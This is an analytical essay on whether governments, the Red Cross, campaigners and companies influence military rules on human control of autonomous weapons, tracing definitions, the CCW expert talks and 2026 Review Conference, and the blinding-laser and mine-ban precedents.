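# How outside pressure affects military rules on human control of autonomous weapons

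## What human-control standards require, and how to tell whether outsiders changed them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Armed forces already own such weapons. Since the early 2010s, governments, the Red Cross, campaign groups, technology companies and legislators have argued over what part people must keep in decisions to use them. A human-control standard is any rule on that question. States have not agreed on one. In November 2026, a conference of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which most of the talks take place, ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on the subject because the United States and Russia opposed it (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Meanwhile, armed forces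 write their own rules. Whether outsiders influence those rules depends first on what the rules require, and the main wordings differ more than they seem to.

### Which weapons count

The usual definition of autonomous weapons comes from the United States military. Its 2012 directive covered weapons that select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) recorded at the time. The current text, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps this wording but drops the word "human".

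An old example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, which is a drone that waits over an area for a target and then dives into it. Since the early 1990s, the Harpy has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters by itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls it "arguably" autonomous under the American definition. The directive supports a firmer classification, because the crew chooses the kind of target and the munition chooses the specific radar. Other loitering munitions fall outside the definition, such as early versions of the American Switchblade 600, which operators largely piloted until the final dive.

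With a remotely piloted drone such as the MQ-9 Reaper, a crew on the ground still flies the aircraft, picks the target and releases the weapon. A decision-support system does not fire weapons. The Maven Smart System, which the US military uses, merges data from satellites, drones and other sensors and shows possible targets to staff, who formally decide. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so on a plain reading it does not cover this kind of software, even when the officer approving a strike has little other information.

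These boundaries are less clear than the examples suggest. In September 2026 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, where states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2017, adopted a working description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. It covers weapons and other components, "operating together", that can identify, select and engage a target and kill without a human operator stepping in. In EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari objects that "operating together" is loose. A sensor or a piece of analytical software might count as part of a weapon merely because it can feed data to one. Some decision-support systems would then fit the description, and states might have to give them the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires of its parties before they field a new weapon.

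Definitions also differ on whether they depend on what a weapon can do or on what its owner means to do with it. The chair of the expert group said, according to a United Nations transcript of the closing hours, that the description depends on capability and that the designers' purpose is irrelevant. The United States classes a weapon as "semi-autonomous" if the military intends it to engage only targets that an operator has selected. According to Just Security, the Altius drones made by Anduril, an American arms company, can carry out a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that a person makes the final decision on each target. The Pentagon could class an Altius used this way as semi-autonomous, but on the chair's reading it would probably be an autonomous weapon.

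The two texts agree that an operator may also select a group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but that specifying a type, such as "tanks of this model," does not count as selecting targets. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation that its scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is no longer clear that anyone selected what they hit.

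### Three wordings and one munition

Campaigners and many states ask for *meaningful human control*, under which people understand, direct and can stop each use of force. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, 42 states argued for the phrase in a joint statement to the expert group in September 2025. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, asked for it the same month. Stop Killer Robots (2026) argued that without such control, nobody can be meaningfully responsible for what the weapon does. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body with a special role in the laws of war, also uses the phrase in *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

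The United States directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise *appropriate levels of human judgment* over the use of force, but it doesn't specify those levels. According to Just Security, American diplomats defended this vagueness in 2016 by arguing that the right level depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the directive's 2023 revision for missing an opportunity to clarify the requirement.

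The CCW drafts used a third phrase, *context-appropriate human judgement and control*. A draft of November 2024 prohibited states from employing a weapon that operates without it, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* notes, and the phrase was still in the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025). In the last week of talks, the chair reversed the order to "control and human judgment". Delegates treated the change as significant. In the transcript published as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel's delegate welcomed it because the old wording invited people to read it as ongoing human control over the operation of the system. The British delegate also preferred the new order, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that lawful use may require. Canada preferred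 to keep the old order.

Suppose a crew launches a Harpy to wait over a stretch of front line and dive at an air-defence radar when one switches on. None of the standards puts numbers on such a mission. What each would ask comes to roughly this:

| | Meaningful human control | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Context-appropriate human judgement and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target type** | Objects that are military by nature, such as an air-defence radar; some supporters would ban attacks on people outright | Any lawful target, but three senior officials must approve a weapon that picks its own | Types of target that the user can restrict |
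| **Area** | Small enough for the crew to know what else is there | Whatever fits the intentions of commander and operator | An area the user can limit, with no fixed maximum |
| **Duration** | Short enough for that knowledge to stay true | Whatever fits those intentions | A period the user can limit, with no fixed maximum |
| **Supervision** | Someone able to direct each attack; for the ICRC, control over the effects may do | None after launch, unless the design provides for it | Depends on context; states disagree |
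| **Ability to abort** | A person can call off the dive | The munition breaks off, or asks an operator, if it cannot stay within its limits | Depends on context; states disagree |

The entries on area and duration under meaningful human control are inferences from the demand that people understand what the weapon will do. The main disagreement is over the last two rows, and the sides are not simply supporters and opponents of control.

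The ICRC told the expert group that international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, requires people to be able to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. A Harpy with no radio link could meet that standard if its crew limited it to a small area, a short time and a narrow set of targets. It would fail the campaigners' version because nobody could stop it. Singapore took the practical objection further in opposing a proposed clause that would require people to remain able to act on their judgment throughout the system's operation. It said the clause seemed to contradict the notion of autonomy, and that an air-defence system facing a missile seconds away leaves a human no time to intervene. That example supports the objection for air defence, but much less for a munition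 that circles for a long time before finding a target.

The ICRC and the more permissive states disagree about who may skip a safeguard. The ICRC wanted the limits on targets, area and time to bind every user as a minimum, with the details decided case by case. Canada answered that the measures should depend on context and are not cumulative obligations. Russia went furthest. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting that followed, its delegate accepted that human control is important but said that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves, a position that lets a government endorse almost any wording.

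The American standard is stricter than its central phrase suggests, but its requirements are mostly procedural. Three senior officials must approve a weapon like the Harpy before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. They must first check, among other things, that it completes its attacks within the time and area its users intended. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the department's AI principles also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. A weapon is exempt from the senior review if an operator can override it and it defends a crewed ship or a base against incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for any weapon if there is an urgent military need.

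### Declared policy, internal rule and practice

A standard can enter a military at three levels: declared policy, which is what the state says; internal rules, which are what the military orders; and practice, which is what its forces do. Mostly, diplomats and ministers write the policy, and defence officials and their lawyers write the rules. Commanders, crews and the engineers who set up the weapon determine practice, often far from the people who write the policy or the rules. A change at one level doesn't reach the level below unless someone has both the authority and a reason to apply it there.

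In Britain, the stated policy on human control and the instructions to the military can differ without anyone breaking a promise. According to The Cove, a Ministry of Defence policy paper calls for "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", while the ministry's instruction on AI, Joint Service Publication 936, calls for "appropriate human oversight". Campaigners who count the policy paper's wording as a victory may therefore not have changed any rule that British officers must follow.

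A US Defense Department official has described a stricter rule than the written one. The official told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and cited Directive 3000.09. The directive doesn't require this. It defines weapons that act without further intervention by an operator and sets out how to get them approved. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. According to Just Security, the directive means that the military does not currently authorize offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and there are no known reports to the contrary. It would be closer to the text to say that the military does not authorize them without senior approval.

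Practice can be stricter than the rule. According to Lawfare, some Pentagon leaders mistook the review process for a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous systems, and a programme manager who believes that will avoid autonomy even where the directive permits it. Practice can also be looser than anyone admits, but outsiders will struggle to prove it because wreckage seldom shows whether a person chose the target. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya engaging convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer, STM, disputes that the drone acted autonomously and maintains that a person carries out such strikes.

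### What outsiders can offer or withhold

An outside actor here means any government, institution, company or group that is not part of the military it tries to influence. Other governments have the most to trade. They can offer weapons, intelligence, a place in joint operations, or limits on their own conduct in return for similar limits. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decides by consensus, so governments can also withhold agreement there, and a state under pressure can block the rule meant for it.

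The ICRC and the UN offer legal interpretation and draft text, but they cannot compel anyone. In August, the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on the elements a binding instrument should contain. Campaign groups use publicity and embarrassment, and they track how many states support negotiations. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), 76 states did by September 2026, and Stop Killer Robots had identified 70 of them as CCW parties, which would have been enough to open negotiations if the 128 parties decided by majority vote.

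Companies and investors control products a military wants to buy or financing it needs. In February 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out partly over the use of Anthropic's model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons. Legislators hold the strongest position because they can attach conditions to the defence budget and write rules the military must obey, but they do not always want more restraint. In June 2026, the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved provisions that stress human judgment and ultimate human responsibility but also urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

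### Tests of influence

Outsiders tend to take credit when a military adopts a rule they asked for. Five questions help to decide whether they deserve it.

One test is whether the change came after the pressure. This is the easiest test to pass and proves the least. Human Rights Watch published its first report calling for a ban on autonomous weapons on 19 November 2012, and the Pentagon issued its first directive on them two days later. Two days is too short for a defence department to draft, clear and sign a directive, so this sequence doesn't show that the report caused it.

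A rule change that follows outside pressure may have been due anyway, because militaries revise their rules on a schedule. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* gives the department's obligation to reissue directives within set periods as one reason for the 2023 revision. According to Lawfare, the old text's ten-year term ran out at the end of 2022. Anyone who credits campaigners with the 2023 text has to point to wording that a routine update would not have produced.

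One test of outside influence is whether the military had to give anything up, for example by cancelling a weapon, slowing a programme, or letting a target go. Horowitz called the 2023 revision "not a major policy change", which suggests the military gave up little. A state can give up even less when it agrees to an international text. Before the expert group adopted its report in 2026, Turkey placed on record that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and require no constant control over a weapon. A state that agrees on those terms has given up very little. But even large concessions don't prove outside influence, because a military may accept them for its own reasons, such as fear that its drones will hit its own troops.

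Comparing a state with similar states that faced no outside pressure is the most informative test of whether that pressure changed its rules, and the hardest to run. States that join a treaty often already behaved as it requires, so their compliance may reflect selection rather than the treaty's influence. Technical limits can also be mistaken for the effect of pressure. According to Just Security, policies of restraint often derive from such limits, such as vulnerability to hacking and the risk of unintended engagements. If armies with no campaign at home also keep a person in control of their drones, unreliable software explains the practice better than public opinion does. Few armies are alike enough for a clean comparison, so researchers will often have to settle for a partial match.

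A rule was not firmly established if it disappears with a new government, a war or a better targeting algorithm. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" stayed in the Pentagon's directive from 2012 to 2023, through two changes of president. It faced a harder test in 2026, when a White House memorandum called for faster adoption of AI in warfighting and gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. Outside pressure may matter most at such times, by stopping officials from loosening a rule. This influence is easy to miss because the text stays the same. Showing it requires evidence that an insider proposed a looser version and dropped it because of the pressure.

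## Negotiating rules in a forum where every state can block

The CCW dates from 1980, and most of its rules on weapons are in five attached protocols, on subjects such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Since 2013, most of the governments that want binding limits on autonomous weapons have been trying to add a sixth protocol.

### How the convention makes a rule

A protocol starts with a mandate, a sentence or two in which the parties decide what a group of experts may discuss and should produce. The experts are mostly diplomats, advised by lawyers and military officers. They meet for a week or two at a time while their chair writes and revises a draft. If the parties agree on the draft, they adopt it as a protocol, and each government then decides whether to ratify it. The protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it and binds only states that have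 accepted it.

Until ratification, the parties decide by consensus, so any one delegation can block a mandate, a sentence in the experts' report or a finished protocol by objecting. It can also hold up the agenda, as Russia did on the first day of the November 2026 conference. Objecting early is most useful, because a government that keeps the word "negotiate" out of a mandate will probably never have to reject a finished treaty in public.

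Governments block protocols even though nobody can make them ratify, probably because they expect an agreed protocol to cause them trouble even if they stay out. Allies would be likely to raise it before joint operations, and critics to cite it after every disputed strike. That would suggest that norms have some force even on states outside a treaty. But blocking takes a delegation little effort, so the expected trouble need not be large.

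Supporters of a treaty tolerate the veto because it keeps the major powers in the negotiations. According to the United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, South Africa asked for a clear negotiating mandate and, in the same speech, warned against moving the subject to another forum. South Korea wanted all major states involved so that the work would stay practical. If the United States, Russia, China and India all accepted a rule, it would cover a large share of the world's important military forces.

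Because every state can block a text, the negotiation favors governments that are content with no result. They lose nothing if the talks collapse, so they can keep asking for deletions, and each time the governments that want a result must choose between a weaker text and no text.

### From informal meetings to a draft

In November 2013 the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting on autonomous weapons, and experts met three times between 2014 and 2016. The Fifth Review Conference then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, as Digital Watch records. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which affirm that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles don't specify how much control a person must have. At the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, the parties could not agree to start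 negotiations and only extended the talks.

The need for consensus led to last-minute cuts in the report from the group's 2023 session. In a United Nations transcript from March 2026, a Pakistani delegate who was there recalled that at one or two in the morning on the final night, delegations were still being asked whether they could live with each passage. He said "we ended up deleting almost everything from the report". He exaggerated somewhat, because the chair of the 2026 talks could still borrow language from the 2023 report.

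Later in 2023 the parties gave the group a more ambitious mandate, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording postponed the main dispute, because an instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, and the group had to agree only on elements of one. But it now had to produce text. It had 30 days of formal meetings over three years, and from its second session in 2024 it worked on a single draft that the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, repeatedly revised. Delegations therefore had to object to particular words rather than to the whole idea, as they could before.

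Support for negotiating on the basis of this draft grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready, according to *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs into Details* (2025) by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. Varella (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the number rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week in March 2026, partly because a group of African states joined. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among the supporters, more than half of all parties to the convention.

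### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The draft of December 2025 gave human control some practical content. In it, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), context-appropriate human judgement and control is "needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful, and states "should" ensure it through five measures:

- A person in a responsible chain of command assesses the legal obligations.
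- Users limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.
- Someone can deactivate the system in time, or it destroys or disables itself.
- Users keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

A crew launching a Harpy under these rules would set in advance which radars it may attack, in what area and until what time. The crew would not have to watch it dive at its target. The December draft was therefore already closer to the Red Cross's idea of control over effects than to the campaigners' demand for control over each attack.

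In the March 2026 session, the American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella. Many delegations rejected this wording. Care describes an attitude, and a commander can take care over a launch without knowing what the weapon will hit.

The last week began on 31 August. On Thursday 3 September, with a day and a half left, the chair circulated a revised report and explained his changes, according to a United Nations transcript. He had cut a paragraph on the manufacture of unlawful systems and related matters because neither "shall" nor "should" could win consensus. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, he said, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have.

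Switzerland called the new version a minimum and warned that further deletions would jeopardize the whole package. Brazil said that further dilution would be untenable. Armenia welcomed the safeguards on reliability. The group adopted its report a day and a half later, early on Saturday, though it was formally still Friday because the chair had proposed stopping the clock. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version no longer mentioned reliability, predictability, explainability or traceability. The warnings from Switzerland and Brazil had failed because everyone knew how much the two states wanted a report, and both joined the consensus.

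The table compares the December draft with the adopted report. It relies on Human Rights Watch's list of what was lost and on statements delegations made the following week.

| | December 2025 draft | Report of 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Central phrase** | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| **Law that control must serve** | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only |
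| **Ethics** | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | No reference |
| **Making, stockpiling and transferring systems that cannot be used lawfully** | States "shall refrain", with exceptions for training and countermeasures | Paragraph deleted |
| **Design and development** | States "must" take the rules into account | No reference |
| **System changing its own mission parameters** | Not significantly, unless a person intervenes | No limit, according to France |

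Removing design and development from the standard matters most for militaries' internal rules. Engineers decide whether anyone can call off a weapon before a crew receives it. A standard that covers only use can prohibit an officer from launching that weapon, but it can't require a ministry to buy a different one.

Predictability and the other three terms were not in the December draft, so supporters must have got them added during 2026 before they were removed. Some delegations objected that humanitarian law has no agreed meaning for such words. The text still requires that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. The chair had already softened that passage on Thursday, arguing that nobody can ensure that a person understands something, only that they are able to. An army could therefore meet the requirement by providing a good manual, even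 if the operator has not read it.

One change, by contrast, may have broadened the report's scope. In the description of an autonomous weapon, "operating together" replaced "functionally integrated". Aurel Sari, writing in EJIL:Talk!, finds the new phrase too loose and says the old one excluded equipment the weapon can do without, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The chair maintained that the two phrases mean the same thing. If Sari is right, the report covers more equipment than the draft did but sets weaker requirements for it.

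Only a general requirement on human control remains. States accept that control and human judgment are necessary for complying with the law, and the report partly describes how people exercise them. Italy's delegate noted that they may do so "directly or indirectly". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece had preferred the old phrase but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that people exercise the control. Because the requirement depends entirely on legal compliance, a government that believes its weapon obeys the law will conclude that it has enough control over it, and no outside body checks that conclusion.

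The report has some value, though the chair was generous in calling it "a monumental result". The United States, which had refused the words "human control" in March, told the preparatory meeting in September that the paragraphs on control and human judgment reflected "critical advances". Other governments can now quote that statement back to the United States.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

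The 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the group that wanted a binding protocol, according to JURIST. Magnus Løvold reported from the conference in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that a proposal to negotiate one by 2028 had a clear majority early in the week, and that a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Løvold favours a treaty and freely blames Russia and the United States, but gives the fullest account of the drafting.

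The larger European states wanted less than a fully binding protocol. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that France proposed a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts and that Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a protocol. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules, as did the United States.

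The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). One delegate called this "kicking the can down the road". In September, the United States had made a better case for more time by naming questions the experts had not settled, such as when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. It had also asked for more sessions each year and for subgroups on legal and technical problems. The group had been meeting for only ten days a year, so more sessions would give it the extra time without a five-year wait.

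Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. It held up the agenda on Monday and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the other parties carried on informally. By Thursday evening the text included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, which according to Løvold nobody seemed able to explain. The majority then retreated to "a protocol", an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both were gone from the text.

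Under the final mandate, the Group of Governmental Experts will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The word "elaborate" may matter less than the night's events suggest, because it can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, on a proposal that Russia itself sponsored, and it adopted the convention five years later. The loss of the word "protocol" is more serious, because a protocol binds the states that ratify it, while an instrument need not bind anyone.

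The mandate leaves open whether the instrument will be binding, whether it will prohibit anything and how far it may go beyond existing law. According to JURIST, the experts are to recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework when they finish, but Politico reported that the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. Either way, the parties will decide by consensus in 2028, and Russia can object again.

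The new mandate is a small step beyond the 2023 one, which was for elements of an instrument rather than the instrument itself. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters accepted it because they feared leaving with nothing.

It is hard to tell from the outcome how many governments a campaign would have to persuade. Russia objected to the word "negotiate" so firmly that no other state needed to. Løvold writes that its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If Russia had given way, the United States might have blocked the word itself, or it might have let it pass and stayed outside the protocol. One state's veto lets other reluctant states stay quiet. For the same reason, the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding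 instrument on autonomous weapons* is weaker evidence of support than it seems. JURIST describes these states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, and a state risks little by saying it is open to negotiations when Russia is certain to object.

### The Red Cross proposal and the General Assembly

In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC asked states to keep all the elements then in the experts' draft and to add two substantial restrictions. One would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. The other would limit all other autonomous weapons to attacking military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and air-defence radars, which are military however they are used. A farmhouse or a bridge can also become a lawful target if soldiers use it, but a sensor that recognises shapes can't easily detect when that use starts or stops.

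Under these rules a Harpy could still hunt radars, but a small drone that looks for infantry could not pick its own targets, however accurate it was. ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is "not something that you can fix with better technology". Russia's delegate claimed nearly the opposite in September, that autonomous weapons can reduce harm of the kind humanitarian law tries to prevent. Better accuracy would be a good answer to the worry about farmhouses, but not to Hinds's objection, which would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. Governments that reject the ban on targeting people therefore have to argue about ethics, which the experts' report no longer covers.

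In August the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called for quick negotiations. Digi.no's *FN og Røde Kors advarer mot «drapsroboter»* (2026) reported their warning that the world was dangerously close to letting machines independently select people as targets. The ICRC, backed by the Secretary-General and Pope Leo, wanted binding rules within a year. In Geneva, about a dozen governments supported that deadline.

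The General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes show what the same governments do when none of them has a veto. In November 2025 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, passed a resolution urging the CCW parties to complete the elements with a view to negotiations. The vote was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, and the United States and Russia both voted against. Such resolutions are not binding, and many of the 156 states have no autonomous weapons to give up. But the American vote was a change in position, because the United States had voted for the Assembly's resolutions on the subject in 2023 and 2024.

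### The ban on blinding lasers

Defenders of the CCW often point to Protocol IV, which the parties adopted in Vienna on 13 October 1995. It prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision, meaning the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses. It also bans the transfer of these weapons. This is a rare case of a weapon being banned before any army had used it widely. The protocol took effect in 1998, and more than a hundred states have joined, including the United States, Russia and China.

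The campaign against blinding lasers began in 1986, when Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject. The ICRC held expert meetings between 1989 and 1991, at which doctors described the injuries the lasers would cause. The United States opposed a ban for most of this time. It was developing several laser systems, including the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted device that could damage optical sights and the eyes behind them. In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published a report on blinding lasers that drew attention to the American programmes, and members of Congress pressed the Pentagon to stop them.

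At the start of September 1995, before the Vienna conference opened later that month, Defense Secretary William Perry announced that his department prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations on a ban. The protocol that the conference adopted uses almost the same words. In October the Army cancelled the Laser Countermeasure System. The United States did not formally accept the protocol until 2009.

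The American policy arguably made the protocol possible, since the United States could have blocked it under the consensus rule. The protocol did not cause the policy, so counting thirty years of American restraint as compliance with Protocol IV is the selection error described earlier.

Outsiders may still have had influence. Perry's decision reversed an earlier position, came a few months after the programmes were exposed, and referred to the negotiations. A conference with a fixed date forces officials to settle what their delegation will say, so a ministry may have to make a decision it has put off for years. The Pentagon also had its own reasons. Cheap blinding lasers would have threatened American pilots and gunners, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale that year. The evidence doesn't show whether Perry acted out of fear of foreign lasers or embarrassment over America's own,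 and he may well have needed both reasons.

The ban also required armies to give up little. Perry's policy and the protocol allow the lasers that armies value most, those for range-finding and guiding weapons, even if these blind someone by accident. The Army gave up one device whose job it could do by other means. Autonomy is harder to single out and give up. It is largely software, it works on weapons that armies already own, and it is most useful where jamming cuts the link to the operator. Armed forces have also begun to depend on it, while no army depended on blinding people in 1995. The laser case therefore supports only the claim that the CCW can turn restraint into law once the major powers have chosen it.

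### Have the talks changed anyone's policy?

If discussion alone changes policy, some governments should have changed theirs since 2013 without a treaty requiring it. Several have changed what they say. In 2018 China told the experts that it wanted a protocol banning the use, but not the development, of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though it defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. The number of states ready to negotiate on the draft nearly doubled in a year. Most of these states are not major producers of autonomous weapons, so the new position required them to give up little.

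The American record is mixed evidence that the talks change states' positions. Between March and September 2026, the delegation went from refusing "human control" to praising "control and human judgment". The talks plausibly caused this change, since it came through six months of drafting and has no other obvious explanation. But the phrase the United States accepted no longer puts "human" directly before "control", and the surrounding text had become weaker in ways the Americans wanted. Meanwhile, the American vote in the General Assembly went from yes to no after a change of president, and that election shifted the country's position more in one year than the experts had in ten.

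Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that the country's position on regulation "remains unchanged". Turkey still holds that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument.

There is much less evidence that the talks changed militaries' internal rules. The Pentagon's directive is older than the talks, and its 2023 revision was due anyway. Britain wrote its military instruction on AI during the talks, but its term, "appropriate human oversight", is not one the experts were negotiating. The British policy paper does use the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement", which resembles wording in the Geneva draft, but the paper appeared in 2022, two years before the draft, so any influence ran from the paper to the draft. The United States, Russia, China, India and Britain all spoke at the September 2026 meeting, and none of them credited the talks with changing its own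 military's orders. Diplomats seldom volunteer such information, so their silence proves little, but supporters of the talks would have benefited from having an example to cite.

The talks may change military rules more slowly, through the people who attend. Belgium's delegate said in March that commanders want weapons with predictable effects because they will answer for mistakes, and that arms makers want guidance on their legal risks. Britain's delegate expected the September text to start discussions among lawyers and engineers. A military lawyer who has spent three years on the difference between a type of target and a specific group of targets may well ask about it at the next weapons review. India and the United States have both proposed that states tell one another how they apply the law or the agreed elements at home. If they do, outsiders might finally see whether the talks affect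 internal rules, though both proposals would let each government decide what to report.

### The case for moving elsewhere

Løvold concludes that states serious about the subject will now have to pursue rules outside the CCW, because ten years of growing majorities have not produced a negotiation and the new mandate keeps the procedure that prevented one. Another reason is that time is short, as drones with these functions are getting cheaper and easier to build. Outside the CCW, supporters could start again from the December 2025 draft and restore what they gave up for American and Russian consent. Groups of states did something similar for anti-personnel mines, on which the CCW had produced weak rules, and for cluster munitions, on which it had produced none.

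States can also take a treaty to the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Within a week its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. China abstained but joined in 2020. Russia also abstained and has stayed out, and the United States signed but never ratified. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons do not have a finished text to take to the Assembly, only a list of elements.

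Panama has proposed two half-measures. In September it suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of parties call a conference on a new protocol. That would get around a blocked mandate, but the conference would probably still adopt its text by consensus. Panama also proposed that, without a mandate to negotiate, the expert group meet for at most five days a year, which would at least free diplomats for work elsewhere.

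The argument against moving negotiations to another forum is that a treaty without the main producers would bind few of the relevant forces. A weaker standard might restrain more weapons if Russia and the United States accepted it. Both resist binding rules, as do Israel, which developed the Harpy, and Turkey, which developed the Kargu-2. None of the seven states leading the push for a protocol is a comparable producer. India warned against "parallel sets of rules", and Russia called discussion in other forums counterproductive.

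A CCW protocol, like a treaty negotiated elsewhere, would apply only to governments that ratify it. This weakens the argument for staying in the CCW on the grounds that an outside treaty wouldn't bind the major powers. By staying, supporters of new rules can get those powers to agree to a text, but so far the powers have agreed only to language they can read as requiring nothing new. A treaty made elsewhere would lack their agreement and would have to influence them indirectly, through allies that had joined, suppliers of components, or the embarrassment of staying out.

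The threat to leave might also give states leverage inside the CCW. Russia wants the subject to stay in Geneva, where it has a veto, and would have none over a treaty that others negotiated elsewhere. Russia still did not accept the word "negotiate" in November. Perhaps it doubted that the others would leave, and it had some reason to, since South Africa argued against leaving even while demanding negotiations.

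## Treaties that the major military powers do not join

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons who want to negotiate it outside the CCW have two precedents. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also called the Ottawa Convention, covers anti-personnel mines. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 covers most bombs, shells and rockets that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area. Both ban the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of these weapons. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably start with similar gaps in membership, given American and Russian opposition.

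The governments and campaigners behind the mine ban expected some states not to join, but they assumed that a strict treaty with incomplete membership would spread a norm better than a weak one with wide support (Bower 2011, *Authority in the Breach?*). They therefore refused any exception for particular places or periods, including the one the United States wanted for Korea. The cluster munitions treaty followed the same plan. Negotiators finished the text on 30 May 2008, and 94 states had signed it by 4 December (Corsi, *Towards Peace Through Legal Innovation*). But many of those states had no cluster munitions to give up, and the plan works only if the treaty also changes what the major powers that have not joined do.

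### How a ban can reach a state outside it

A treaty does not legally bind a state that has not joined it, so any influence on that state has to come through people who have other reasons to care about the treaty.

Stigma is the most general influence. Once most governments treat a weapon as unacceptable, a state that keeps it has to defend itself even to its friends, though the embarrassment may not make it give the weapon up. In March 2022 the American ambassador to the UN, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, condemned Russia for bringing cluster munitions to Ukraine and said that such weapons had no place on the battlefield. American officials then narrowed the statement to weapons "directed against civilians". Pomper (2024) attributes their difficulty to the country's own position, since the United States recognises the harm these weapons do to civilians and to its reputation but has not given them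 up.

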